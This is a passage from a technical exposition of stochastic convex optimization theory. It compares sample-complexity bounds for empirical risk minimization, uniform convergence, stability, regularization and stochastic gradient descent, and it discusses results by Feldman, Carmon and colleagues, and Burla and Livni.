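Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021), in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*, removed the second term by bounding the excess risk directly. Excess risk compares x̂ with x*, and F_S fluctuates at both points in nearly the same way, so most of the fluctuation cancels. To make this precise, they replaced the error at x̂ by the average error at the minimizer of a second, independent sample. Stability makes the cost of this replacement of order γ log m. What remains is an average of m independent loss differences. Strong convexity bounds their variance by 2L²/μ times the expected excess risk, the same variance condition that local Rademacher complexity uses. The expected excess risk is already close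 to order 1/m, so the average of m such differences fluctuates by about 1/m as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of ERM is at most a constant times

(L²/(μm)) · log(m) · log(1/δ).

This settles the 2009 question up to a factor of log m. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy note that a localized analysis could not have proved the bound, because local uniform convergence fails for these losses.

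Strong convexity matters here because a weaker kind of stability does not give a logarithm. In the 2010 journal version, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a nonconvex problem in which ERM is stable on average but occasionally fails completely. Two decisions have expected loss 0. The empirical loss of one is the average of m random signs, and the empirical loss of the other is the negative of that average. All other decisions have expected loss 1, but some fit the sample and have an empirical loss just below zero. ERM chooses one of these only if the m signs cancel exactly. Its excess risk is 1 with probability 7.3 percent for 100 draws, and still 0.8 percent for 10,000 draws.

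Such cases have a general remedy, though it changes the algorithm. We split the sample into about log(2/δ) parts plus one more, run ERM on each of the first parts, and keep the result with the lowest average loss on the last part. This goes wrong only if ERM fails on all of the first parts.

### The price of an inexact solver

As the covering proof showed, uniform convergence also gives a guarantee for solvers that stop before the exact minimum. Stability gives a much weaker guarantee for these solvers.

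Suppose a solver stops at a point x whose empirical loss is η above the minimum. Strong convexity puts x within √(2η/μ) of x̂, and the Lipschitz property then gives

F(x) − F(x̂) ≤ L√(2η/μ).

To make this at most ε, the solver must reach an accuracy of η = με²/(2L²). The requirement is quadratic in ε, and the missing-coordinate example shows that it can't be relaxed in general. The point te_j with t = √(2η/μ) has an empirical loss exactly η above the minimum, and its excess risk is

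√(η/(2μ)) + η.

With μ = 0.1, a solver that stops within 0.001 of the minimum of F_S may return a point with an excess risk of 0.07. To guarantee an excess risk of about 0.01, it must get within 0.00002 of the minimum. Exact minimization succeeds only because the minimizer of F_S has a small excess risk. Avetisyan and colleagues point out that the example needs only finitely many coordinates, as long as d is large enough compared with 2^m to make an unseen coordinate likely.

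### Regularization rescues the first example

The curvature that saved ERM need not belong to the original problem. If the losses are convex and Lipschitz but not strongly convex, we can add (μ/2)‖x‖² ourselves and minimize

F_S(x) + (μ/2)‖x‖².

This is regularized ERM. The added term distorts the objective, but by at most μR²/2 on a domain inside a ball of radius R. The regularized losses have Lipschitz constant at most L + μR, so the stability bound applies to them, and the expected excess risk on the original problem is at most

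μR²/2 + 4(L + μR)²/(μm).

A small μ keeps the distortion small, and a large μ keeps the minimizer stable. Setting μ = 4L/(R√m) balances the two and gives a bound of

(4LR/√m) · (1 + 8/m).

For L = R = 1 and 10,000 draws, this is about 0.04 in any dimension. The sample size for accuracy ε is of order L²R²/ε², without the factor of d that appears in the covering bound. In the first missing-coordinate problem with c = 0, regularized ERM returns the origin on every sample, while plain ERM may return e_j.

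Feldman and Vondrák's bound gives a high-probability version. With a slightly larger weight, of order log(m)/√m, the excess risk for L = R = 1 is at most a constant times log(m/δ)/√m with probability at least 1 − δ. This result confirmed another conjecture of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues.

The solver must be even more accurate here, because μ is now small. In Avetisyan and colleagues' version, μ is ε/R² and the solver must reach an accuracy of ε³/(128L²R²), which is about 0.000008 when L = R = 1 and ε = 0.1.

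Uniform convergence fails on a ball of any radius r, since re_j still has an error of r/2. So the quadratic penalty can't be working here in the way people often think, as a softer way to restrict the domain to short vectors, where uniform convergence is easier to prove. A fixed restriction to ‖x‖ ≤ r couldn't replace the penalty either. If c is always 0, ERM on the smaller ball may return re_j, with excess risk r/2. If c is always e₁, every point of the smaller ball has excess risk at least (1 − r)/2. Whatever r we choose, either r/2 or (1 − r)/2 is at least 1/4.

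The same penalty works whether c is always 0 or always e₁. It selects the origin in the first case, and in the second it selects e₁ once coordinate 1 is present in at least a fraction μ of the draws, where μ shrinks as the sample grows.

### Where strict consistency fails

By Vapnik's key theorem, ERM is strictly consistent if and only if one-sided uniform convergence holds. In the strongly convex example, F exceeds F_S by t/2 at te_j, so one-sided uniform convergence fails, and so does strict consistency.

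To see where it fails, remove every point whose expected loss is below a cut, which we call a here because c is taken. Set μ = 1/2, choose any a up to 1/2, and let t = 2a. The point te_j survives the cut, because

F(te_j) = a + a² > a.

Its empirical loss is a². So at every sample size, the smallest expected loss among the surviving points is at least a, while the smallest empirical loss is at most a². At a = 0.1, these bounds are 0.1 and 0.01. The two minima don't approach each other as m grows, so strict consistency fails at every cut between 0 and 1/2.

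Ordinary consistency needs only that no surviving point have a lower empirical loss than x*, which has zero. For μ = 1/2, the expected loss at x is at most ‖x‖, so every surviving point has length at least a and empirical loss at least ‖x‖²/4 ≥ a²/4. ERM therefore never chooses a surviving point, even though such a point's empirical loss may be a tenth or less of its expected loss.

### The objection that the example is trivial

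Vapnik introduced strict consistency to exclude problems with a dominating decision, and the example can look like one. With c = 0 in every draw, the origin has the lowest loss for every value of α, so ERM picks it regardless of the data.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues replied that they set c to zero only to simplify the calculation. The problem includes every distribution of c in the unit ball, and the algorithm is not given the distribution. No single decision minimizes the loss for every draw, because the minimizer depends on c. The stability theorem covers all these distributions.

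We can also change the distribution so that no decision dominates and uniform convergence still fails. Let coordinate 1 be present in every draw, let c be 0 with probability 0.6 and ½e₁ with probability 0.4, and let fair coins determine which other coordinates are present, as before. The origin is still the minimizer of F. When c = ½e₁, the loss is 1/2 at the origin and μ/8 at ½e₁, so neither point is better on every draw.

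ERM's output now depends on the sample. It returns the origin unless more than half of the sampled values of c are ½e₁, and the probability of that falls from 15 percent for 25 draws to about 2 percent for 100. Along an unseen coordinate, F_S rises by only μt²/2 from its value at the origin, while F rises by at least 0.3t more than that, and more data does not reduce this gap.

### Stability as a condition for learnability

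In classification, uniform convergence determines whether any algorithm can learn. The missing-coordinate problems show that neither uniform convergence nor the success of ERM determines this in general stochastic optimization. In the 2010 paper, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that stability determines learnability in this general setting.

They assumed bounded losses and called a problem learnable if some algorithm's expected excess risk tends to zero at a rate that holds for every distribution. Their theorem says that a problem is learnable if and only if some algorithm has both of the following properties:

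- It is stable. If we replace each observation in turn by any other value, the average change in the loss at the output tends to zero as m grows, at a rate that holds for every sample and every value of z on which we measure the loss.
- It nearly minimizes F_S. The expected gap between its empirical loss and the minimum of F_S tends to zero at a rate that holds for every distribution.

Stability and near-minimization are sufficient by the argument already used for strongly convex losses. Stability bounds the expected value of F − F_S at the output, and near-minimization ensures that the expected value of F_S there is at most F(x*) plus a small amount. The expected excess risk is therefore at most the stability bound plus that small amount.

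For the converse, let A be any algorithm that learns the problem. A may be neither stable nor a near-minimizer, so we define a new algorithm that runs A on √m of the m observations and ignores the rest. Replacing an ignored observation doesn't change the output. If the losses are at most B in absolute value, the average change in loss over all m replacements is at most 2B/√m, so the new algorithm is stable, and it still learns, though more slowly.

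It remains to show that the new algorithm nearly minimizes F_S, even though it ignores most of the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first proved that, in any learnable problem, the minimum of F_S tends to the minimum of F. They ran A on a small number of values drawn at random from the sample S, and looked at its output in two ways:

- The small sample comes from the uniform distribution on S, whose expected loss is F_S. Since A learns under every distribution, its output nearly minimizes F_S.
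- Unless some value was drawn twice, which is unlikely, the small sample is also an ordinary sample from the original distribution. So the output nearly minimizes F as well. The unused part of S is independent of the output, so F_S and F nearly agree there.

The minimum of F_S is therefore close to the minimum of F. The new algorithm's output has an expected loss close to the minimum of F. Its empirical loss is close to its expected loss because the algorithm chose it without using most of the sample. Its empirical loss is then close to the minimum of F_S, as required.

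In the first missing-coordinate problem, regularized ERM learns. Its empirical loss is within μR²/2 of the minimum of F_S, and μ tends to zero slowly enough to keep the algorithm stable. Plain ERM minimizes F_S exactly and fails because it is unstable. In classification, every near-minimizer learns if any algorithm does, so regularized ERM can't succeed where plain ERM fails.

The theorem is much harder to use than the VC dimension, because applying it requires finding an algorithm rather than checking a property of the losses. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues derived a universal method from a version of the theorem that allows randomized outputs. For each sample size, the method searches over all algorithms for the one that minimizes the sum of worst-case empirical suboptimality and worst-case instability. It learns every learnable problem, but the search is far too large to carry out.

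A successful algorithm does not have to be stable either. Suppose the decisions are the finite subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, and the loss is 1 if z belongs to the chosen set and 0 otherwise. One algorithm returns the empty set if any two sampled values are equal, and the whole sample otherwise. When it returns the whole sample, its empirical loss is 1, the worst possible. If z has a continuous distribution, the expected loss is zero, because a new draw almost never repeats an old one. If the distribution is discrete and a large sample has no repeats, the sampled values are unlikely to have much total probability, so the expected loss is small. This algorithm learns the problem even though it is unstable and does not come close to minimizing F_S. The theorem guarantees only that some stable near-minimizer also exists, and here the algorithm that always returns the empty set is one.

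## Lower bounds on the samples needed for uniform convergence and for minimization

In infinite dimension, ERM can succeed while uniform convergence fails at every sample size. In d dimensions, order d/ε² samples are enough for both, up to a logarithmic factor. To determine whether ERM can succeed with fewer, we need lower bounds, which prove that a given number of samples is not enough. The losses here are convex and 1-Lipschitz, and the domain is the Euclidean unit ball in d dimensions.

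### One bad distribution is enough

A sample complexity has to cover every distribution in a family, so to prove that m samples are too few, we only need one distribution on which they fail with probability above δ. We can choose this distribution after fixing m, d and ε, and it can be contrived. A lower bound therefore doesn't show how ERM performs on typical problems, or even on the same distribution with more samples.

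A biased coin gives the simplest example. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let z be +1 or −1, and let the loss be |x − z|. The coin is biased by ε toward a side b, so z = b with probability 1/2 + ε. On this interval |x − z| equals 1 − zx, and therefore

F(x) = 1 − 2εbx.

The minimizer is b, and the excess risk at x is 2ε(1 − bx). This is at most ε only if bx ≥ 1/2, so x must have the same sign as b. Any algorithm that reaches accuracy ε therefore also identifies the direction of the coin's bias.

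That takes order 1/ε² tosses. The expected number of +1s in m tosses differs by 2εm between the two biases, while the actual number has a standard deviation of about √m/2. Cheng and colleagues make this exact with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Each toss adds at most 16ε² to the divergence between the two cases, and a test that is right with probability at least 1 − δ in both cases needs a total of at least ½ log(1/(2δ)). For δ up to 1/4 and ε up to 1/8, every algorithm therefore needs

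m ≥ log(1/(2δ))/(32ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this lower bound is 720 samples. The true requirement is higher, because even the best test, which is to choose the majority outcome as ERM does, takes about 6,800 tosses to be right 95 percent of the time.

With 40,000 tosses of the same coin, the majority is wrong only about 3 times in 100,000, and whenever it is right, ERM has no excess risk. Hinder and Jiang (2026), in *Asymptotic Lower Bounds for Continuous Optimization*, stress this limitation of the usual lower bounds, which pick a new hard problem for each sample size. On any one of those problems, convergence can become exponentially fast once the sample exceeds that size. To get problems that stay hard, they nest infinitely many coin tests inside ever smaller intervals. The excess risk is then close to order 1/√m at infinitely many sample sizes.

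The coin test works in any dimension, since the loss can depend on the first coordinate alone. Using d coins, one per coordinate, doesn't improve the lower bound on the unit ball. *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization* (2010) proves a bound for d coins that grows with the size of the largest cube inside the domain. In the unit ball, that cube extends only 1/√d from the center in each coordinate, which cancels the gain from the extra coins. Stochastic gradient methods need only order 1/ε² samples, so the lower bound has the optimal order for the best algorithm.

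### More directions than dimensions

To find how many samples ERM needs, we have to look for a weakness that other algorithms don't share. In the missing-coordinate example, ERM fails because some coordinate direction is missing from all m sample points. Since there are only d coordinate directions, d must be about 2^m for this to happen. Feldman got the same effect in dimension proportional to m by using many more directions.

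In d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular to each other, but far more can be at least 60 degrees apart. To show this, we use vectors whose coordinates are all +1/√d or −1/√d, so that each has length 1. Two such vectors are less than 60 degrees apart when their inner product exceeds 1/2. If they are chosen at random, their inner product is an average of d random signs, so by Hoeffding's inequality this happens with probability at most e^(−d/8). Each vector we pick therefore rules out at most a fraction e^(−d/8) of the candidates, and we can pick at least e^(d/8) vectors, which is more than 2^(d/6). We call this set W. In 600 dimensions it has more than 2^100 members, about 10^30.

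Each draw z in Feldman's problem is a random subset V of W, which contains each direction with probability 1/2, independently of the others. The loss is

f(x; V) = max{1/2, the largest inner product ⟨w, x⟩ over w in V}.

The loss is a maximum of convex functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1, so it is convex and 1-Lipschitz. At the origin it is always 1/2, the lowest value it can take. At a direction w in W, the loss is 1 if V contains w and 1/2 otherwise, because every other direction in W has an inner product of at most 1/2 with w. The expected loss at w is therefore 3/4, which is 1/4 above the minimum.

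Now draw m subsets. A given direction is missing from all of them with probability 2^(−m). If m ≤ d/6, the probability that no direction is missing is at most

(1 − 2^(−m))^(2^(d/6)) ≤ 1/e.

So with probability at least 63 percent, some direction w appears in none of the sampled subsets. The empirical loss at w is then 1/2, as low as at the origin, so ERM may return w, which has an excess risk of 1/4. For constant accuracy, ERM therefore needs a number of samples proportional to the dimension d, while stochastic gradient methods need a number that doesn't depend on d.

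Feldman checked several ways in which one might hope to escape this result:

- Smooth losses don't help. He replaced each inner product by a function that is zero except in a small cap around w, where it rises quadratically. ERM still fails at m ≤ d/6, with an excess risk of 1/128.
- Losses that are easy to compute don't help. With directions taken from an error-correcting code, d/2 different losses are enough, and a computer can evaluate each in time proportional to d.
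- A penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates doesn't help either, unlike the quadratic penalty of regularized ERM. Feldman shifted the problem to a region where all the relevant points have nonnegative coordinates, so that the penalty is linear there, and then subtracted the same linear function from every loss.

ERM can do far worse if we drop the Lipschitz condition and require only that the losses be convex and lie between 0 and 1. The construction uses the same idea. We place M points evenly around the edge of a disk in the plane, and each draw puts a narrow spike of height 1 on a random half of them. After up to about log₂ M draws, some point probably still has no spike, so ERM can choose it even though its expected loss is 1/2. Since M can be as large as we like, m_ERM is infinite, although other algorithms learn such problems from about 1/ε² samples, up to a logarithm.

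### Order d/ε² for uniform convergence

The same random subsets give the lower bound for uniform convergence. If a direction w appears in a fraction q of the sampled subsets, then

F_S(w) = 1/2 + q/2, while F(w) = 3/4.

The gap is |q − 1/2|/2, so it reaches ε when q is 2ε away from 1/2. Counting how often w appears is the same as counting heads in m tosses of a fair coin. The probability that q is at least 1/2 + 2ε is no smaller than 2^(−cmε²) for some constant c. There are at least 2^(d/6) directions, and their counts are independent. So for

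m ≤ d/(6cε²),

the probability that at least one direction is off by ε is more than 1/2. Anchoring at the origin doesn't change the error, because every loss equals 1/2 there.

For example, when d = 600 and m = 1,000, the probability that a given direction appears in 600 or more of the 1,000 subsets is about 1 in 7 billion. With 10^30 directions, it is practically certain that some do, and F_S is too high by at least 0.05 at each of them.

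This matches the covering bound up to a logarithmic factor. The covering bound doesn't use convexity, so in the worst case convexity reduces the sample size needed for uniform convergence by at most that factor.

These errors don't affect ERM, however. Suppose every direction in W has appeared at least once. Any minimizer x of F_S has a loss of 1/2 on every sampled subset, so its inner product with every direction in W is at most 1/2. Its loss is therefore 1/2 on every possible subset, and its excess risk is zero. If W has 2^100 directions, 107 draws are enough for all of them to appear with probability above 99 percent. ERM then has zero excess risk, while uniform convergence to within 0.05 still fails after 1,000 draws.

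### Order d/ε + 1/ε² for ERM

To get a lower bound for ERM that grows as ε shrinks, Feldman made each direction rare. Let V contain each direction with probability 2ε instead of 1/2, for ε below 1/4. The expected loss at w is then

F(w) = 1/2 + 2ε · 1/2 = 1/2 + ε.

A direction missing from the sample again has an empirical loss of 1/2, so ERM may return it, and its excess risk is now exactly ε. The probability that a given direction is missing is (1 − 2ε)^m, which is at least e^(−4εm). With at least e^(d/8) directions, some direction is missing with probability above 1/2 whenever

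m ≤ d/(32ε).

For d = 600 and ε = 0.05, this means that 375 samples are not enough.

The two bounds differ because different errors in F_S make uniform convergence and ERM fail. Uniform convergence fails if F_S is off by ε anywhere. That happens most easily where the loss varies most from draw to draw, which is why Feldman included each direction half the time. But F(w) is then 1/4 above the minimum, so an error of ε is far too small to make ERM choose w. Making directions rarer lowers F(w) to only ε above the minimum, but the loss at w is then almost always 1/2, so F_S is much more accurate there.

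*The Sample Complexity Of ERMs In Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff, 2023) explains the difference with two pairs of coins. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε from one that does so with probability 1/2 − ε takes order 1/ε² tosses. Distinguishing probability ε from probability 2ε takes only order 1/ε, because the number of heads in m tosses then has a standard deviation of only about √(εm).

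ERM is also subject to the coin test, like every other algorithm. Since its sample complexity has to cover both kinds of distribution, it is at least of order

d/ε + 1/ε².

The term d/ε is the larger of the two when d is above 1/ε. With a fixed failure probability, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this is how matters stood in 2016:

| What we want | Samples needed, at least | Samples known to be enough in 2016 | For d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01 |
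|---|---|---|---|
| Some algorithm succeeds | 1/ε² | 1/ε² | 10,000 |
| ERM succeeds | d/ε + 1/ε² | d/ε² | between 110,000 and 10 million |
| Uniform convergence | d/ε² | d/ε² | 10 million |

Feldman could not close the gap in the middle row. The only upper bound for ERM came from uniform convergence, so ERM might have needed as many samples as uniform convergence in the worst case. He left open the problem of finding the true rate, or even proving a lower bound of higher order than d/ε + 1/ε². Carmon and colleagues later proved that d/ε + 1/ε² is essentially the true rate.

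### The objection that ERM was merely unlucky

In Feldman's example, the origin minimizes both F and F_S for every sample. An ERM that always returned the minimizer with the smallest norm would therefore return the origin and never fail. The lower bound applies to the worst empirical minimizer and does not determine how well the best one performs.

A real solver may still end up at a bad minimizer. *The Sample Complexity of Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2024) shows that ordinary gradient descent on F_S can generalize as badly as the worst-case ERM. A better rule for choosing among the minimizers might still fix the problem.

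Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had ruled out good empirical minimizers in exponential dimension by adding a small term that made the bad minimizer unique. Feldman found a similar change much harder to analyze in his own example, and asked whether the bad minimizer could be unique there. He also asked whether every good point could have a noticeably higher empirical loss than the bad minimizer, because otherwise a solver that stops slightly early might still return a good point.

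In February 2026, Burla and Livni answered both questions. For every m, they constructed a problem in dimension d = 6m with strongly convex, 1-Lipschitz losses. With probability at least 1/2 over the sample, every point whose empirical loss is within order m^(−3/2) of the minimum has excess risk above a fixed constant, so stopping slightly early doesn't help. Strong convexity makes the exact minimizer unique, so no tie-breaking rule can help either.

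The constant in the proof is below 0.0001, but it doesn't shrink as m grows, whereas the excess risk of regularized ERM on the same problem falls like 1/√m.

### How to make the bad minimizer unique

Burla and Livni start from Feldman's version with an error-correcting code. Each draw is a number i between 1 and k = 2m, all equally likely, so a sample of m draws leaves at least half of the numbers unseen. The code assigns to each list v of k signs a unit vector g(v) in 2k dimensions, called a codeword. Any two codewords have an inner product below 1 − β, for a fixed β > 0. For a vector y in this space, the first part of the loss is

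h(y; i) = max{s(1 − β), the largest ⟨g(v), y⟩ over all v with vᵢ = +1},

where s is a constant of at most 1/3.

Let v_S be −1 at every sampled number and +1 at every other number, and consider the point y = s · g(v_S). For a sampled i, the maximum doesn't include g(v_S), so the loss is at its minimum of s(1 − β). For an unseen i, the maximum includes g(v_S), so the loss is s. Unseen numbers have a total probability of at least 1/2, so the excess in this part of the loss is at least sβ/2. The origin is still a good minimizer of the empirical average of h, as in Feldman's example.

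We now need a term that favors g(v_S) over the origin. A fixed linear term can't do this, because the bad codeword depends on the sample. Burla and Livni therefore add k more coordinates, written u, to record the sample. They also add a linear term in u whose expectation is zero, so it doesn't affect F. Its average over a sample isn't exactly zero, and it pushes each coordinate of u toward the corresponding sign in v_S. A quadratic penalty keeps u bounded.

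A further term links the two parts:

max{0, the largest value of a⟨v, u⟩ − b⟨g(v), y⟩ over all sign lists v}, with a and b positive.

This term is the same for every draw, and it is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions. Once the signs of u match v_S, the list that maximizes a⟨v, u⟩ is v_S. The term then equals a⟨v_S, u⟩ − b⟨g(v_S), y⟩, and moving y toward g(v_S) reduces it. With a quadratic penalty of curvature μ on y, the unique minimizer of F_S has y = (b/μ) · g(v_S). If s = b/μ, this minimizer is the bad point described above.

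The exponent 3/2 comes from the limit on b. The constant a is of order 1/m and each coordinate of u is of order 1/√m, so getting one sign of v wrong lowers a⟨v, u⟩ by only order m^(−3/2). If b were much larger than that, a different list could attain the maximum and move y toward the wrong codeword. So b is at most of order m^(−3/2), and to keep s = b/μ constant, μ must be of that order too.

Strong convexity then extends the argument to approximate minimizers. If a point's empirical loss exceeds the minimum by at most a small enough multiple of μ, the point is so close to the empirical minimizer that its expected loss is nearly as large as the minimizer's.

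Gradient descent eventually reaches such points. Burla and Livni showed that it can overfit by a constant amount once the step size times the number of steps is of order m^(3/2). In earlier examples where gradient descent failed because it ran too long, it needed a number of steps exponential in m.

### Curvature and the stability bound

The losses in this example are strongly convex, and the stability argument proves that ERM works for such losses. The two results are compatible because the curvature μ is so small. For 1-Lipschitz losses, the stability argument bounds the expected excess risk by 4/(μm). With m = 10,000 and μ = m^(−3/2) = 10^(−6), the bound is 400, which is uninformative because the excess risk on the unit ball can never exceed 2.

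Burla and Livni also have a version for larger curvature. For μ between m^(−3/2) and m^(−1/2), there is a problem in dimension 6m on which the excess risk of ERM is, with probability at least 1/2, at least of order

1/(μm^(3/2)).

The same holds for every point whose empirical loss is within order 1/(μm³) of the minimum. This lower bound is smaller than the stability bound by a factor of order √m for every μ in the range, so the two bounds are consistent.

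The stability bound and the lower bound are informative for different values of μ, with the change at about μ = 1/m. Below that value, the stability bound is larger than any possible excess risk, while the lower bound shows that ERM does worse than the order 1/√m that regularized ERM achieves. Above it, the stability bound becomes nontrivial, and the lower bound drops below 1/√m. Burla and Livni state that the stability bound gives the true rate, 1/(μm), when μ is of at least order 1/√m. They leave the exact rate open for smaller μ.

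Regularized ERM avoids the lower bound by using a much larger curvature, of order 1/√m. The empirical loss of its output can exceed the minimum of F_S by as much as order 1/√m, so the output need not be one of the approximate minimizers that the theorem covers. For m = 10,000, the theorem covers points whose empirical loss is within about one millionth of the minimum, ignoring constants, while the output of regularized ERM may be about one hundredth above it. Nobody has yet determined whether there are problems in which every point whose empirical loss is within some intermediate amount of the minimum fails.

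Like Feldman's bounds, these results prove only that bad problems exist. Burla and Livni argue that such problems are worth studying because regularized ERM and stochastic gradient descent work on every convex Lipschitz problem with a sample size that doesn't depend on d. ERM fails on their example, so this success can't come from a property that all empirical minimizers of convex problems share.

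## The upper bound that separates minimization from uniform convergence

Feldman's lower bounds left open whether ERM needs as many samples as uniform convergence in the worst case. In 2023 Carmon and colleagues proved that it doesn't. Suppose that every loss is convex and 1-Lipschitz on the Euclidean unit ball in d dimensions and takes values between −1 and 1. Then for any distribution and any ε between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 3/4 once

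m ≥ 3d log(40/ε)/ε + 40/ε².

Every point x with F_S(x) ≤ F_S(x*) + ε has excess risk at most 40ε.

Assuming that the losses are bounded does not restrict the result, because anchoring them at the origin enforces the bound. Up to constants and a logarithmic factor, d/ε + 1/ε² samples are therefore enough for ERM, which matches Feldman's lower bound.

Feldman had proved that uniform convergence needs at least order d/ε² samples. The new upper bound for ERM holds for every distribution in the same family and for every empirical minimizer. When d and 1/ε are both large, this bound is smaller than d/ε², even with its logarithm, which proves that ERM needs fewer samples than uniform convergence. Comparing two upper bounds would not have proved this, because the larger one might be loose.

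### Splitting each loss at the minimizer

Assume for now that the losses are differentiable. Let g(z) be the gradient of f(·; z) at x*, g its expectation, and g_S its average over the sample. Carmon and colleagues split each loss difference into a straight part and a curved part:

f(x; z) − f(x*; z) = ⟨g(z), x − x*⟩ + D(x; z).

The straight part is the change in the loss if it followed its tangent at x*. The curved part, D(x; z), is the height of the loss above that tangent, which mathematicians call the Bregman divergence. With D(x) for its expectation and D_S(x) for its sample average,

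F(x) − F(x*) = ⟨g, x − x*⟩ + D(x),

F_S(x) − F_S(x*) = ⟨g_S, x − x*⟩ + D_S(x).

If x* lies inside the ball, g is zero and D(x) is the whole excess risk. If x* lies on the boundary, g need not be zero, because F may slope downward toward the outside. But F cannot slope downward from x* into the ball, so ⟨g, x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in the domain.

If a loss has a kink at x*, many lines touch its graph from below at that point. Their slopes are called subgradients, and we need to choose one for each z so that the last inequality still holds. For example, suppose the loss is |x − z| on the interval from −1 to 1, where z is 0 with probability 0.6 and +1 or −1 with probability 0.2 each. At x* = 0, the slopes for z = +1 and z = −1 cancel. For z = 0, any slope between −1 and 1 is a subgradient. Slope 0 gives g = 0, as required, while slope 1 gives g = 0.6 and makes the straight part negative to the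 left of x*. Carmon and colleagues show that a suitable choice always exists.

### The straight part needs 1/ε² samples in any dimension

Each g(z) has length at most 1, so the average of m independent copies satisfies

E‖g_S − g‖² ≤ 1/m.

By Markov's inequality, g_S is more than ε away from g with probability at most 1/(ε²m), which is at most 1/40 when m ≥ 40/ε². On all other samples, the error in the straight part at x is at most

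‖g_S − g‖ · ‖x − x*‖ ≤ 2ε,

because no two points of the ball are more than 2 apart.

This holds for every x at once, although we only had to estimate one vector. We don't need a net, so the dimension does not appear.

### The curved part needs d/ε

Here convexity does its work. A convex function never goes below its tangent, so D(x; z) is never negative. It is also at most 4, since the loss and the tangent each change by at most 2 across the ball. A quantity between 0 and 4 with a small mean λ can only rarely be large, so its variance is small as well, at most 4λ. Bernstein's inequality, a refinement of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account, then gives

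P(D_S(x) ≤ D(x)/2) ≤ exp(−D(x)m/40).

For a point with D(x) of order ε, the exponent is of order εm. Hoeffding's inequality would give only ε²m.

Two loss differences can have the same mean of 0.01 but very different distributions. One is 1/2 with probability 0.02 and 0 otherwise. The other is +1 with probability 0.505 and −1 with probability 0.495. After 10,000 draws, the probability that the average is below half the mean is less than 1 in 10 trillion for the first and about 31 percent for the second. The curved part of a convex loss always resembles the first kind. Without convexity, it could resemble the second, and the proof would fail at this step.

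The rest is a covering argument. Carmon and colleagues take an ε/3-net of the ball with at most (12/ε)^d points. The probability that D_S(y) is at most half of D(y) at one or more net points y with D(y) ≥ 16ε is at most

(12/ε)^d · exp(−0.4εm).

The probability of failure is small once m exceeds order d log(1/ε)/ε. The earlier covering proof used a net of about the same size but needed d log(1/ε)/ε² samples, because the probability of failure at each net point shrank only like exp(−constant · ε²m).

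### Putting the parts together

At net points with D(y) < 16ε there is nothing to check, because D_S(y) is never negative and so cannot be less than D(y)/2 − 8ε. On a sample where neither part fails, every net point therefore satisfies

D_S(y) ≥ D(y)/2 − 8ε and ⟨g_S, y − x*⟩ ≥ ⟨g, y − x*⟩ − 2ε.

We add the two inequalities and use ⟨g, y − x*⟩ ≥ 0. Moving from y to a point x within ε/3 of it costs at most another ε/2, so

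F_S(x) − F_S(x*) ≥ ½[F(x) − F(x*)] − 10.5ε for every x in the ball.

If F_S(x) is at most ε above F_S(x*), then the excess risk of x is at most 23ε. Carmon and colleagues finish the proof slightly differently, which gives the 40ε in their theorem.

The inequality limits how far F_S can underestimate the rise of F, but not how far F_S can overestimate it. The allowed underestimate grows with the excess risk.

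Feldman's random subsets give a numerical example of the difference from uniform convergence. In 600 dimensions, with about 10^30 directions and 1,000 draws, F_S has an error of 0.05 at some directions. The straight part is zero because every loss is flat around the origin, and D(w) = 1/4 at each direction w. D_S(w) would fall to half of that only if w appeared in at most 250 of the 1,000 sampled subsets. The probability that this happens for any of the 10^30 directions is below 10^(−26).

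The two terms in the rate come from different problems. In the version of Feldman's example with rare directions, the loss has only a curved part, and D(w; V) is 1/2 with probability 2ε and 0 otherwise. In the test with a biased coin, the loss 1 − zx is linear, so the curved part is zero and all the noise is in the slope. Carmon and colleagues compare the first case to classification when some rule makes no mistakes, and the second to classification with noisy labels. They found it somewhat surprising that both kinds of behavior appear in one model.

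### Solvers that stop early

The theorem covers every point with F_S(x) ≤ F_S(x*) + ε, so it applies to a solver that stops within ε of the minimum of F_S. To guarantee an excess risk of at most 0.01 with the constant 40, the solver must get within 0.00025 of the minimum. This tolerance is proportional to the target excess risk, as it is under uniform convergence. But the stability argument for strongly convex losses requires a tolerance proportional to the square of the target.

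The missing-coordinate problem, where nearly minimizing F_S can be much worse than minimizing it exactly, doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only when m is larger than d. The problem requires a dimension of about 2^m. Burla and Livni's example, in which the unique minimizer of F_S fails, has d = 6m, so the theorem doesn't apply to it either.

### How local the proof is

Cheng and colleagues cite both this theorem and the 2009 paper in support of localization. They are partly right about the theorem, because the last inequality of its proof has the same form as the relative error bound from peeling, with s = 10.5ε, and the gradients it uses are all taken at x*.

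But the neighborhood of x* need not be small. In Feldman's example with rare directions, each of the exponentially many directions w has an excess risk of exactly ε and lies at distance 1 from x*. A ball around x* that contains them is the whole domain, so restricting attention to that ball excludes nothing. The theorem has no growth condition on F that would rule out such cases.

The proof is closer to the local Rademacher complexity arguments of Bartlett and colleagues, which rely on low variance instead of short distances. Those arguments require the variance of the loss difference to be at most a constant times the excess risk, a condition that can fail for convex Lipschitz losses. With the biased coin, moving from x* to the opposite end of the interval raises the expected loss by only 4ε, while the variance of the loss difference is nearly 4. The curved part always satisfies the condition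 with constant 4, so the failure comes entirely from the straight part, which does not need the condition because it needs no net.

### Stochastic gradient descent

An algorithm that doesn't minimize F_S can avoid the dimension altogether. Stochastic gradient descent starts at x₁ = 0 and uses each draw once. At step k it computes the gradient h_k of f(·; z_k) at the current point x_k, moves to x_k − γh_k, and returns to the nearest point of the ball if it has left it. Avetisyan and colleagues give a short proof of its rate, which follows the distance to x*. Returning to the ball never increases that distance, and h_k has length at most 1, so

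‖x_{k+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_k − x*‖² − 2γ⟨h_k, x_k − x*⟩ + γ².

By convexity, the inner product is at least f(x_k; z_k) − f(x*; z_k). Now add the inequalities for all m steps. The intermediate distances cancel, and the first is at most 1, which leaves

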